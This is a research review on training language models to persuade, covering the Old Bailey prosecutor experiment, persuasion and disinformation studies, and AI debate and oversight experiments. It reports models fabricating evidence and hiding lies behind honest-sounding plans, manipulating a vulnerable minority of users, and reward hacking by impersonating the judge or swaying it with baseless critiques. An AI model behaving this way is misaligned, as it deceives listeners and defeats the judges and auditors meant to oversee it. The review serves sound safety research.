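Researchers can test whether harder optimization brings more exploits by training one model to persuade another and comparing the persuader's tactics before and after training. In the most direct test, Wei and colleagues built a game from criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A small language model plays the prosecutor and a larger one plays the juror. The prosecutor gets a numbered list of the evidence in a real case and writes three arguments of about 500 words each. After each argument, the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty.

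The list makes lies easy to count, because any witness or document that doesn't appear in the case materials is made up. In an ordinary political argument, a reader would have to research every statistic to find out whether the model had invented it.

Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1,121 cases and kept another 100 for testing. A neutral juror started at a 50% probability of guilt, while a stubborn one started at 10% and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof. The reward was the rise in the juror's probability over the three rounds, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. It did not depend on whether the prosecutor's claims were true or whether the defendant was guilty, although the prosecutor's prompt included an instruction to be honest.

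### What 100 training steps changed

| Against the stubborn juror | Before RL | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief, 4B prosecutor | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Rise in belief, 8B prosecutor | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per game | about 1 | more than 6 |

The stubborn juror started out 10% sure of guilt, so its belief could rise by at most 0.9. Both prosecutors came close to that limit, leaving the juror about 96% sure on average. If only one defendant in ten was guilty, as the juror's starting belief implied, it became almost certain of guilt in many cases where the defendant was innocent. Wei and colleagues measured belief change and tactics, not whether the juror reached the right verdict.

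Fabrications per game more than quadrupled, but the number of different bad tactics per game grew by only a little over 25%. Training mostly made the prosecutors do more of what they already did. The untrained models already invented about one claim per game, so RL had plenty of exploits to amplify.

Fabrication seems to have risen gradually. Wei and colleagues describe it as increasing throughout training, and the inventions at step 50 were already more blatant than those at step 0. This suggests there was no long safe period in which the model improved its honest arguments before it started lying. A mild KL penalty during training didn't prevent the rise.

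The rate of fabrication depended on the audience as well as the number of steps. After 100 steps, 73% of games against the neutral juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with nearly all games against the stubborn one. This is probably because the real evidence is often enough to convince someone who starts at 50%, but not someone who starts at 10% and wants overwhelming proof. If so, a campaign chatbot trained on committed opponents would probably fabricate more than one trained on undecided voters, even with identical settings.

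In one test case, two men stood trial for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first argument, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and explained that the case lacked an eyewitness or a confession. The prosecutor's next argument cited a handwritten note from one of the defendants that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also cited surveillance video from a pub, timed to the minute, although the trial took place before the First World War. Neither item was on the list, and the juror's explanation had shown the prosecutor what to invent. A cap on the number of drafts wouldn't have prevented this, because the trained model wrote the argument in a single attempt.

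After their courtroom training, both prosecutor models also fabricated substantially more in two games they had never trained on, and the larger model's count more than doubled. In one game, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy.

### Why the reward favored invention

Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games between the two models to find out which tactics went with larger changes in belief. The games used various instructions, some of which told the prosecutor to use only one tactic. A language-model auditor recorded which of 42 tactics appeared in each game. The researchers classed 31 of these tactics as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. Some cases have stronger evidence than others, and some instructions produce better prosecutors, so the researchers subtracted the average effect of each case and each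 instruction before correlating tactics with the juror's final belief.

Misrepresenting the evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher belief in guilt. Logical appeals were also associated with it, as was anchoring, which means giving the listener an early reference point. The reward therefore didn't distinguish logical appeals from manipulative tactics, and training could favor whichever were easier to find. These correlations don't prove that any one tactic moved the juror, because a prosecutor might use several in the same argument.

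Even if logic works too, a case contains only so much evidence, which is probably part of why the prosecutors lied so much. A prosecutor with a dozen pieces of evidence can use up the good arguments in the first round, but it can invent new evidence in every round.

The juror's instructions also made fabricated evidence unusually effective. The juror was told that the prosecutor might withhold some evidence but that whatever it revealed was always true. Even a perfectly rational juror who believed this would convict on a forged confession. The experiment therefore shows what optimization does to a persuader whose listener can't check its claims and has been told to trust them. A human juror would ask to see the confession, but someone who has stopped checking what an AI assistant says is in much the same position as the model juror.

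Wei and colleagues also tested whether the prosecutor models recognized their invented claims as false. They collected 100 invented claims from each model at training steps 0, 50 and 100, then asked all three versions of the model whether each claim was true. Some tests gave the model only the case and the evidence. Others put it back in the middle of the trial, where a judge interrupted and required a truthful answer.

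Later versions of the model were worse at recognizing fabricated claims, even though the claims fabricated later in training were easier to recognize. All versions made more mistakes during the trial than outside it. Some of the fabrication was therefore hallucination, in which a model makes a false claim without recognizing that it is false. A definition of manipulation that requires an intention to deceive would miss those cases, although they misinformed the juror just as badly.

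But hallucination can't be the whole explanation. In a further experiment, Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutors both to persuade and to spot invented evidence. The models became almost perfect at spotting inventions, yet they used about as many bad tactics per game as before. Evidently, a model that could recognize a false claim when asked about it would still write one when false claims were rewarded.

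### Instructions, clean examples and penalties

The simplest remedy was to tell the prosecutor which tactics it could use. Before any RL, a prompt that defined all 42 tactics and prohibited the 11 bad ones reduced the number of bad tactics per game by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model. Fine-tuning on clean dialogues helped more. Dialogues from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, reduced bad tactics by 45.1% for the 4B model and 16.4% for the 8B model, while dialogues from the prosecutor's own model reduced them by 19.2% and 27.2%.

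These improvements faded once RL rewarded belief change alone. The models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini used bad tactics somewhat less than the others at the same training step, but all of them soon went back to those tactics. In one game, the prosecutor planned in its written reasoning to present a letter that didn't exist, then promised to make no false claims. In its argument, it dated the letter to 1 November 1849 and told the juror that someone had checked it against the original records. Anyone who judged the model's honesty by its stated plan would have missed the deception.

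Penalties worked much better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of bad tactic the auditor found in a game. A new kind of trick was then worth using only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. Three kinds together would cancel the largest gain possible against the stubborn juror. After 200 steps with this penalty, the results were:

| Model | Bad tactics per game | Rise in juror's belief |
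|---|---|---|
| 4B | down 56.7% | up 27.3% |
| 4B, after GPT-5.4-mini's examples | down 72.1% | up 31.0% |
| 8B | down 55.3% | up 26.0% |
| 8B, after GPT-5.4-mini's examples | down 60.5% | up 48.5% |

All four became more persuasive while using fewer bad tactics, so RL could improve persuasion by legitimate means when bad tactics were penalized heavily enough. They gained much less than the unpenalized models, whose effect on the juror had grown by about 76% (4B) and 132% (8B) in half as many steps. Wei and colleagues call this a trade-off, but much of the lost persuasiveness probably came from invented evidence, and losing that part is a drawback only if the goal is to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty.

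In a rerun of the stolen clothes case, a penalized prosecutor used only the real evidence. It pointed out that a constable had found the clothes under a bed in a locked room, that both defendants had denied seeing the bag, and that they had lied about there being another room. The juror's confidence in guilt rose from 10% to 35% and then to 82%, and it voted to convict after the second round.

The penalty removed more of the coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to believe, than of the distortions. This may be because the auditor's labels were yes or no, so a game with six fabrications incurred the same 0.3 penalty as a game with one. Once a prosecutor had lied, further lies in that game added no penalty. Penalizing each invented claim would fix this, and the auditor was already listing the claims separately.

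Penalties also depend on the auditor, and here a single model played the juror, applied the penalties and counted the bad tactics in the final results. A prosecutor could therefore have learned to avoid only the tactics that this model notices. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes how to test for this kind of behavior by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and checking whether the model acts differently. Changing that belief alone isn't enough, because a model might follow the grader's preference because it assumes its users share it.

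A human check gives some reassurance about the auditor's verdicts. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 games, some from models that had trained for 100 steps with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81. But the students saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement.

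### A more favorable result from similar training

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) also trained a small model to persuade a larger one, but reached a more favorable conclusion. Their 3-billion-parameter model argued for controversial claims, and an 8-billion-parameter model rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7. In three-round conversations, RL raised the average gain in support from 0.21 points to 0.38. Cheng and You report that the trained model included more information and better-calibrated statements, much as the theory of Bayesian persuasion would predict.

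The training also helped against listeners the sender hadn't trained with, so the sender had learned more than the quirks of a single listener. Against one new listener, a Mistral model, the gain rose from 1.34 points to as much as 1.67.

Only Wei and colleagues could check claims against a closed list of evidence, which is the most important difference between the two studies. Cheng and You measured changes in support and how similar a model's messages were to one another, and they illustrate the gain in information with example messages. They also used a language model to classify tactics, and it most often found evidence, credibility and impact. None of these measures would distinguish a real statistic from an invented one. The forged note and the pub video also gave the juror more information, and a reader without the evidence list might have praised the trained prosecutor for being specific.

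Cheng and You's model may also have been optimized much less strongly. An extra 0.17 points is about 3% of their scale's range, while the Old Bailey prosecutors moved the juror by an extra 37 to 49 percentage points. Cheng and You also used half the learning rate and a quarter of the batch size. If fabrication grows gradually with training, their model may have fabricated little.

The tasks differ too. A public controversy has many genuine arguments, most of which appear in a language model's training data, whereas a prosecutor with a fixed file soon runs out of them. Honest improvement may therefore be easier in Cheng and You's setting. A difference in the listeners' trust is a less likely explanation, because Cheng and You also told their listener that the sender used information objectively.

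The difference in measurement alone could explain the disagreement, so Cheng and You's result is only weak evidence that RL teaches models to find reasons. Fact-checking a sample of their models' messages from before and after training would settle much of the question.

### Training on the better of two messages

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used much weaker selection. They had two 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions for each item, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version most of them preferred. This amounts to imitating best-of-2, which has a KL of only 0.19 nats per message.

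Another model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with the source material and flagged problems:

| Flagged messages | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
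| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behavior | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were told to stay truthful. A second training method, which also taught the model to predict the simulated people's comments, gave similar results on average. With that method, a pitch for a watch case called the case silicone, which the product description never mentioned, and a post about a bombing changed the reported death toll from 78 to 80.

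El and Zou's abstract reports relative changes, which sound more alarming than the actual rates. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing was from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's pitches, or about three more pitches in a test set of 1,024. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation was larger in absolute terms, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts became more accurate under both training methods.

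Exact best-of-2 sampling can at most double how often any kind of message appears. Qwen's rate of disinformation in posts rose to 2.4 times its starting level just from fine-tuning on the preferred versions. The model may have exaggerated what those versions had in common. But the number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 41, and doubling would have given 34, so the excess could also be chance.

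El and Zou then asked real people to choose between Llama's product descriptions from before and after the second method of training. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate predicted using the simulated audience. Misrepresentation can explain only a small part of this preference. Even if all of the 2.6% of pitches flagged as misleading had won their comparisons instead of half, that would have added only 1.3 percentage points to the win rate. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the misleading pitches, the gain came mainly from other changes to the text, which didn't necessarily give people better reasons to buy.

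Despite the paper's title, the experiment therefore gives some support to the defenders of weak optimization. Exploits became somewhat more common, but they were not the main result of selection, at least in sales.

Winning and deceiving were also less closely linked than the phrase "Moloch's bargain" suggests. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. With the second training method, Qwen's win rate in sales rose by 7.8 percentage points with this audience, and misrepresentation rose by 6% in relative terms. With the original audience, the win rate rose by only 0.5 points and misrepresentation by 40%. On average, populism and misrepresentation increased with both audiences, but with the new one, campaign disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The amount of dishonesty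 produced by a given amount of selection seems to depend heavily on the audience.

### Exploiting a few users

An average across listeners can hide manipulation of a vulnerable minority. In an earlier experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used RL to train models to win approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception to get it. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

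A reviewer who read 100 random conversations with such a model would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable user, and would otherwise probably see only one or two bad conversations. The overall share of exploits could stay near 2% even if the model manipulated nearly every vulnerable user. Researchers who compare models at different training steps therefore need to decide in advance which people are most likely to be susceptible, and report results for them separately.

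Williams and Carroll rewarded their models for winning approval, not for changing beliefs toward a set target, so the models weren't persuaders in the strict sense. But the results show that models can learn through RL whom to exploit as well as how.

### Model listeners and human weaknesses

The main exploit in the Old Bailey experiment was inventing evidence rather than using a psychological trick, perhaps partly because the listener was a model. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of how far arguments would change beliefs with records of which arguments had persuaded people. Every model's judgements matched the human results only slightly. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and too little to novelty and emotional engagement.

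Training against such a listener strongly rewards a persuader for producing official-looking documents and expert witnesses, but gives it little incentive to learn how to frighten or flatter people. If the listeners were human, the persuader might learn different exploits. People might also punish some fabrications that a model accepts, because they can look things up.

Cheng and You tested whether their model listener behaved plausibly. They showed 149 conversations to 45 people, who judged that the listener had changed its view in a reasonable direction in 77% of first rounds and 85% of third rounds. But people can find the listener's change of view reasonable without being persuaded by the same message themselves. And the sender in these conversations was DeepSeek-R1, a large model that Cheng and You hadn't trained to persuade, so the test doesn't show how people would react to a message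 optimized against the listener.

Wei and colleagues' list of tactics also limits what their auditor could find. Their 31 acceptable tactics include appeals to guilt, fear and anger, artificial time pressure, and priming, which they describe as often unconscious. El-Sayed and colleagues would count several of these tactics as manipulation when used to exploit a listener's biases. But the category of belief coercion covers any statement of the verdict the juror ought to reach, which human prosecutors make in every closing speech. The audit is therefore most reliable for fabrication, where the auditor has a list to check against. A model that learned to win by making jurors feel guilty would have passed the audit and received no penalty in training.

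## Debate experiments with a known right answer

Debate experiments give the persuader an opponent and use questions with a known answer, so they can show whether more persuasive arguments move a judge toward the truth or away from it. In the Old Bailey game, the prosecutor faced no defence lawyer, and Wei and colleagues didn't measure whether the juror reached the right verdict.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge alone. Two systems argue before a human judge, and one system's win is the other's loss. OpenAI explains that if the full reasoning is too long to show the judge, the debaters can narrow their dispute to simpler and simpler factual claims until the judge can settle one directly. The rules don't directly reward honesty, but the hope is that a lie is harder to defend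 than the truth against an equally capable opponent.

### Debaters and consultants

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Over three rounds, one debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. They could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly.

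The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. The voter's chatbot is a consultant in this sense, because its operator picks the target belief in advance and nobody argues back.

| Help the judge received | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
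| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story got about 93% right. The table shows that debate helps judges, but it does not show the effect of harder optimization because all the debaters and consultants used best-of-16.

Khan and colleagues varied the number of drafts, n, using 1, 4, 8 and 16, and also 32 for GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which hadn't seen the story, picked the draft most likely to convince a judge. The researchers then rated persuasiveness in a tournament of 20 debaters built from four models. Selection made debaters more persuasive. For instance, GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 beat its own first drafts 77% of the time.

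In debate, the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Selection helped both sides, but helped the side with the correct answer more. In consultancy, accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive.

That fall in accuracy means that selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for correct ones. If the judge sides with a correct consultant in a share a of cases and with a wrong one in a share b, accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2, which stays the same when a and b rise equally. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at arguing for true answers and bad at arguing for false ones, which left more room to improve at deception. If so, part of the fall reflects the models' initial skills, and the fall might be smaller for a model that already lied well.

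The evidence covers only light optimization. Best-of-16 selection amounts to about 1.8 nats of optimization per argument, or 5.5 over three rounds, and persuasiveness levelled off beyond n = 16. The trend also comes from model judges, not human ones. Human judges did worse with debaters built from weaker models, but that comparison changes the model as well as the amount of selection. In a series of smaller trials with GPT-4 debaters, ranging from no selection to best-of-16, human accuracy in debate stayed between 86% and 92%. Each trial used different questions, so a modest effect of n could have been missed.

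### How an opponent changes the search

Suppose a debater can use a quotation taken out of context, which convinces the judge 90% of the time if nobody objects but only 20% of the time once the judge has seen through it. An honest quotation convinces the judge 70% of the time either way. Without an opponent, the search picks the trick. With one, the trick's success rate is

90% − 70% × r

where r is the chance that the opponent exposes the trick and the judge understands the objection. Once r exceeds 2/7, or about 29%, the same search with the same n picks the honest quotation. If the opponent notices the trick half the time, the judge has to understand the objection in at least 57% of those cases. The opponent therefore weeds out only the tricks it can explain to this particular judge, and a wide enough search might still find others.

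Both debaters still choose their words purely for effect, so Klenk would presumably call both manipulative. If the judge ends up better informed anyway, that supports the view that the harm from selection depends on its setting as well as its strength.

Khan and colleagues' experiment included only part of this mechanism. When ranking drafts, they replaced the opponent's reply with a fixed sentence claiming that the opponent was wrong. The ranking model was given the real opponent's statements from earlier rounds, but not its answer to the draft. Their debaters therefore won mostly by having better material when the judge compared the two sides, and being easy to refute did little to lower a draft's ranking.

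Arcadia Alignment, a research group, ran a closer test in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each of 28 coding, puzzle and proof problems, and a weaker model, the judge, estimated how likely each was to be correct. The researchers selected the solution the judge rated highest out of n, with n from 1 to 20, using either its initial estimate or its estimate after reading a critic's objections. An exploit here is a wrong solution that looks right.

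On the coding problems, harder selection on first impressions convinced the judge more often but produced fewer correct solutions. With a critic as the only change, harder selection produced more correct solutions, as predicted. On the puzzles, harder selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, so a critic isn't always necessary if the judge can already tell good answers from bad ones.

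Searching for the most damaging objections made no clear difference compared with using the critic's ordinary ones. The test was small, with only ten coding problems in the clearest comparison. Adding a rebuttal round helped on code and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of its own speeches so that it would produce more of the kind that convinced the judge. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on questions about stories hidden from the judge, while similar training for consultants had no detectable effect on accuracy. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultant quoted about 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant, and almost all the quotations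 in its second speech repeated ones from its first.

The consultants also learned habits that particularly suited the judge used in training. Their win rates with that judge and with a different judge model had a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.98 for the debaters.

Rebuttal seems to have mattered less than the theory suggests. Arnesen and colleagues also gave the judge side-by-side speeches from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. The judge was right 75% of the time, close to the 77% for debate and well above the 68% for a single consultant. The judge was also as accurate after debates with one speech per side, which left no chance to reply, as after longer ones. This may be because an unsupported claim looks weak next to a rival claim backed by a quotation.

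But even when the judge saw two consultants, accuracy didn't rise as further training made them more persuasive. Seeing both sides helped the judge at any level of training, but optimizing the model harder helped only when it had trained against an opponent.

### Questions without a hidden text

When a judge can't see the story, almost any verified quotation is useful. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps on other kinds of question, using nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

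Choosing the best of four drafts made debaters more persuasive without making the judge noticeably more accurate. More persuasive models led to slightly higher judge accuracy, but mainly on the hidden-text tasks. On most subjects in this study, then, a little more persuasion made judges neither more nor less accurate. The selection method may partly explain this result, because the debater model chose its own best draft and was not trained to predict the judge's decisions.

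Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have given anyway, much as an assistant does when it sincerely recommends something. On the tasks without a hidden text or images, the model's answer was right 84% of the time. A judge who heard only this consultant was about as likely to agree when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, the judge caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected a few more of the right ones.

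*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied questions with checkable answers and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This fits the first part of r in the earlier example, since the opponent has to notice a flaw before explaining it to the judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known science and technology, without any hidden text. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of people who chose the correct claim from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant made no significant difference.

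That is a real gain, but about four people in ten still sided with the false claim after the debate. Results for model judges varied. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance. Carro and colleagues didn't vary how hard the debaters searched for persuasive arguments, so their study shows how much an opponent helps human judges but not whether that benefit grows with optimization.

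### Reinforcement learning against a judge

RL optimizes much harder than best-of-16. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The reward depended only on the verdict of a weaker model acting as judge. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In the other, it also read a critique, and the Gemini model learned to write both solutions and critiques.

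Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions, and later in nearly all of them. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With a critic, these tricks didn't take over, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because nobody would know when to stop training on a question with no answer key.

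In preliminary runs with RL, fixed critics did no better than no critic, so the critic apparently had to keep learning too. A fixed critic was enough in Arcadia Alignment's experiment, perhaps because it used best-of-20 rather than RL, which can gradually teach a model what a fixed critic misses.

The 2024 finding therefore still holds, but in a narrower form. An opponent can make strong optimization produce better answers instead of more effective tricks, and this now holds for RL on mathematics as well as for selecting speeches about stories. For this to work, the judge must be able to follow the objections, and the rules must keep the opponent from exploiting the judge too.

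### Judges whom either side can sway

The opponent is also rewarded for winning, and misleading the judge may be easier than finding real flaws. *AI safety via debate* left open whether debate would work with human judges, and warned that the training could be unsafe even if its result were safe.

In the mathematics experiment, when Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote increasingly long ones and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer critiques. They think debate training leads to this kind of exploitation by default unless the rules restrain the players. A limit of up to 150 words prevented it, but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because attacking them earned more reward.

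Results were worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem. The judge had the solution and could have checked these claims, but the critic easily swayed it. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy, although its replies used capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

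Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, which found that critics exploited the judge with baseless objections even as the solutions became more accurate. A developer who only wants a better solver and never shows anyone the debates may accept this, but it would be unacceptable in persuasion, where what matters is the listener's final belief.

If both sides sway the judge equally, the verdict becomes closer to a coin flip. A weakness shared among judges is more dangerous, because it can consistently favor the false side. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests for this by keeping the evidence and conclusion of each speech fixed and varying only the rhetoric. Carro and colleagues found a hint of the problem when judges of the same kind deliberated in groups. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones,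 though the pattern reversed in mixed groups.

Stronger debaters might also exploit a judge's limited patience. Arnesen and colleagues point to obfuscated arguments, in which a debater draws out the dispute until the judge can't tell where the error lies. No experiment so far has paired human judges with debaters trained with RL for long enough to show how common this would be.

### Persuasion without an opponent

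The voter normally hears from one chatbot at a time. A rival campaign may have a chatbot too, but it won't see or answer the first one's messages. Her position is closest to another of Arnesen and colleagues' comparisons, in which the judge assessed two opposing consultants separately and the researchers averaged the verdicts. Accuracy was 72%, four points higher than with one consultant and five points lower than with debate. Each campaign would also be optimizing its chatbot to persuade a listener who hears no reply. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate under that condition.

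Everyday arguments also lack a tool that verifies quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations from debates, accuracy fell because a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone, so the debaters' own arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Few people check every claim in a chat, even those they could look up, and many political claims have no single text that would settle them.

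An operator could test drafts against an opponent even if the voter never meets one. The system would show each draft to a second model, collect its best objection, and score the draft by how convincing it remained to a simulated voter who had read both. Drafts with invented statistics would then tend to score lower, if the second model could check the statistics and the simulated voter cared whether they were true. A campaign that only wants to change the real voter's mind has little reason to do this, because she won't see the objection and the discarded drafts may be the ones that would have persuaded her most.

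## Experiments on human audiences

The voter's chatbot is modeled on an experiment with real people. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues, in 76,977 sessions with 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. In each session, a person rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the policy again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position and not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. The persuasive effect is how many points higher these people rated the policy afterward than a control group who had no such conversation.

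The average effect was 9.4 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so people weren't only saying what the researchers seemed to want to hear.

### Search and imitation

The second of the three experiments tested two ways to make a model more persuasive, using versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. One was search, in which a reward model picked the best of twelve replies at every turn. The other was fine-tuning on 9,270 conversations from the first experiment that had changed people's views unusually much. Each participant talked to a model with one of these changes, both, or neither.

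| Persuasive effect in points | 8B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Search | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The researchers also used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in each conversation, and a version of it with web access to rate their accuracy. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers, with a correlation of 0.84. Averaged over both Llama models, the two methods had these effects:

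| Change due to | Persuasion | Claims per conversation | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | +2.32 points | +1.15 | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning | +0.26 points | +0.42 | +4.89 points |

The 0.26 could easily be chance, but the other five changes are too large for that.

The search result bears directly on the empirical question because it compares n = 1 with n = 12 from the same base distribution, using real listeners. Light selection made the messages more persuasive and slightly less accurate. As a rough calculation, suppose an ordinary conversation contains five claims, about the average in this experiment, and 75% of them are accurate. Search would raise the number of accurate claims from 3.75 to about 4.5 and the number of inaccurate ones from 1.25 to about 1.7. Most of the added claims would be accurate, but about 37% would be inaccurate, compared with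 25% of the original ones.

The comparison with fine-tuning is the closest thing to a test of search against quantilization on people. The researchers fine-tuned on the top quarter of eligible conversations, which resembles quantilizing with q = 0.25. An exact quantilizer could make no conversation more than four times as likely as before, whereas picking the best of twelve replies seven times in a row could make one up to about 36 million times as likely. At face value, the results suggest that the milder method avoids the loss of accuracy, but it also brought no detectable gain in persuasion.

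The comparison has several confounds, and the source of the training conversations is probably the most serious. Hackenburg and colleagues first discarded all conversations from their weaker models. Judging by the sample sizes, about three-quarters of the remaining conversations came from GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 74% for the larger Llama model and 69% for the smaller one. A Llama model that learns to imitate GPT-4o might therefore become more accurate regardless of how the conversations were selected. A true quantilizer would have sampled from Llama's own replies.

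The instructions also differed. Models without fine-tuning were randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling or presenting facts, while the fine-tuned models apparently received none. The study's description of its design suggests this, and the sample sizes add up exactly if it is true. Since some strategies affect accuracy, part of the 4.89 points may come from this difference in instructions. The estimate for search doesn't have this problem, because it compares models with and without search within each kind of training.

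Finally, the score used to choose the fine-tuning data was noisy. The researchers ranked conversations by how far each person's final rating exceeded the rating predicted from their earlier rating, the issue and their background. How much a person changes their mind depends heavily on their mood and attention, so the top quarter, used for fine-tuning, must include many ordinary conversations with receptive listeners. Fine-tuning may therefore have selected only weakly for persuasiveness, which would explain why it added so little.

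A cleaner experiment would draw the same twelve replies for everyone, using the same model and instructions. Some voters would get the highest-scoring reply, some a random one from the top three, and some a random one from all twelve. Fact-checkers could then compare the claims in each group.

If the effects of fine-tuning and search add up, models with both were about 2.6 points more persuasive and 2.7 points more accurate than the unmodified models. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on persuasion roughly add up, but they don't report the same test for accuracy. If the accuracy effects also add up, an operator who improves the base distribution first can apply some selection afterward and still produce more accurate messages than the unmodified model would.

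Selecting among replies had less effect on commercial models. In the third experiment, choosing from twenty replies raised their persuasion by 0.80 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 0.30 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Selection seems to have done little harm to accuracy where it added little persuasion.

### Information and accuracy

Most of the evidence suggests that the most persuasive models do not rely on psychological techniques, personal data or lies. One would expect them to if they worked mainly by exploiting people.

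Telling the model to lead with facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling made no difference. Appeals to the listener's moral values reduced the effect by 0.8 points, and deep canvassing, in which the model draws out the listener's views before arguing, reduced it by 1.5. Strategies that produced more factual claims generally persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per claim. The number of claims, which the researchers call information density, explained 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested.

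Personalization added only 0.43 points on average, and no method's estimate exceeded one point. Some models received the listener's opinion and reasons for it, and some of the reward models also received facts such as age, education and political party. Tailoring to the individual was not what made these models persuasive in general, though an average could hide large effects on a few vulnerable people, as Williams and Carroll found with simulated users.

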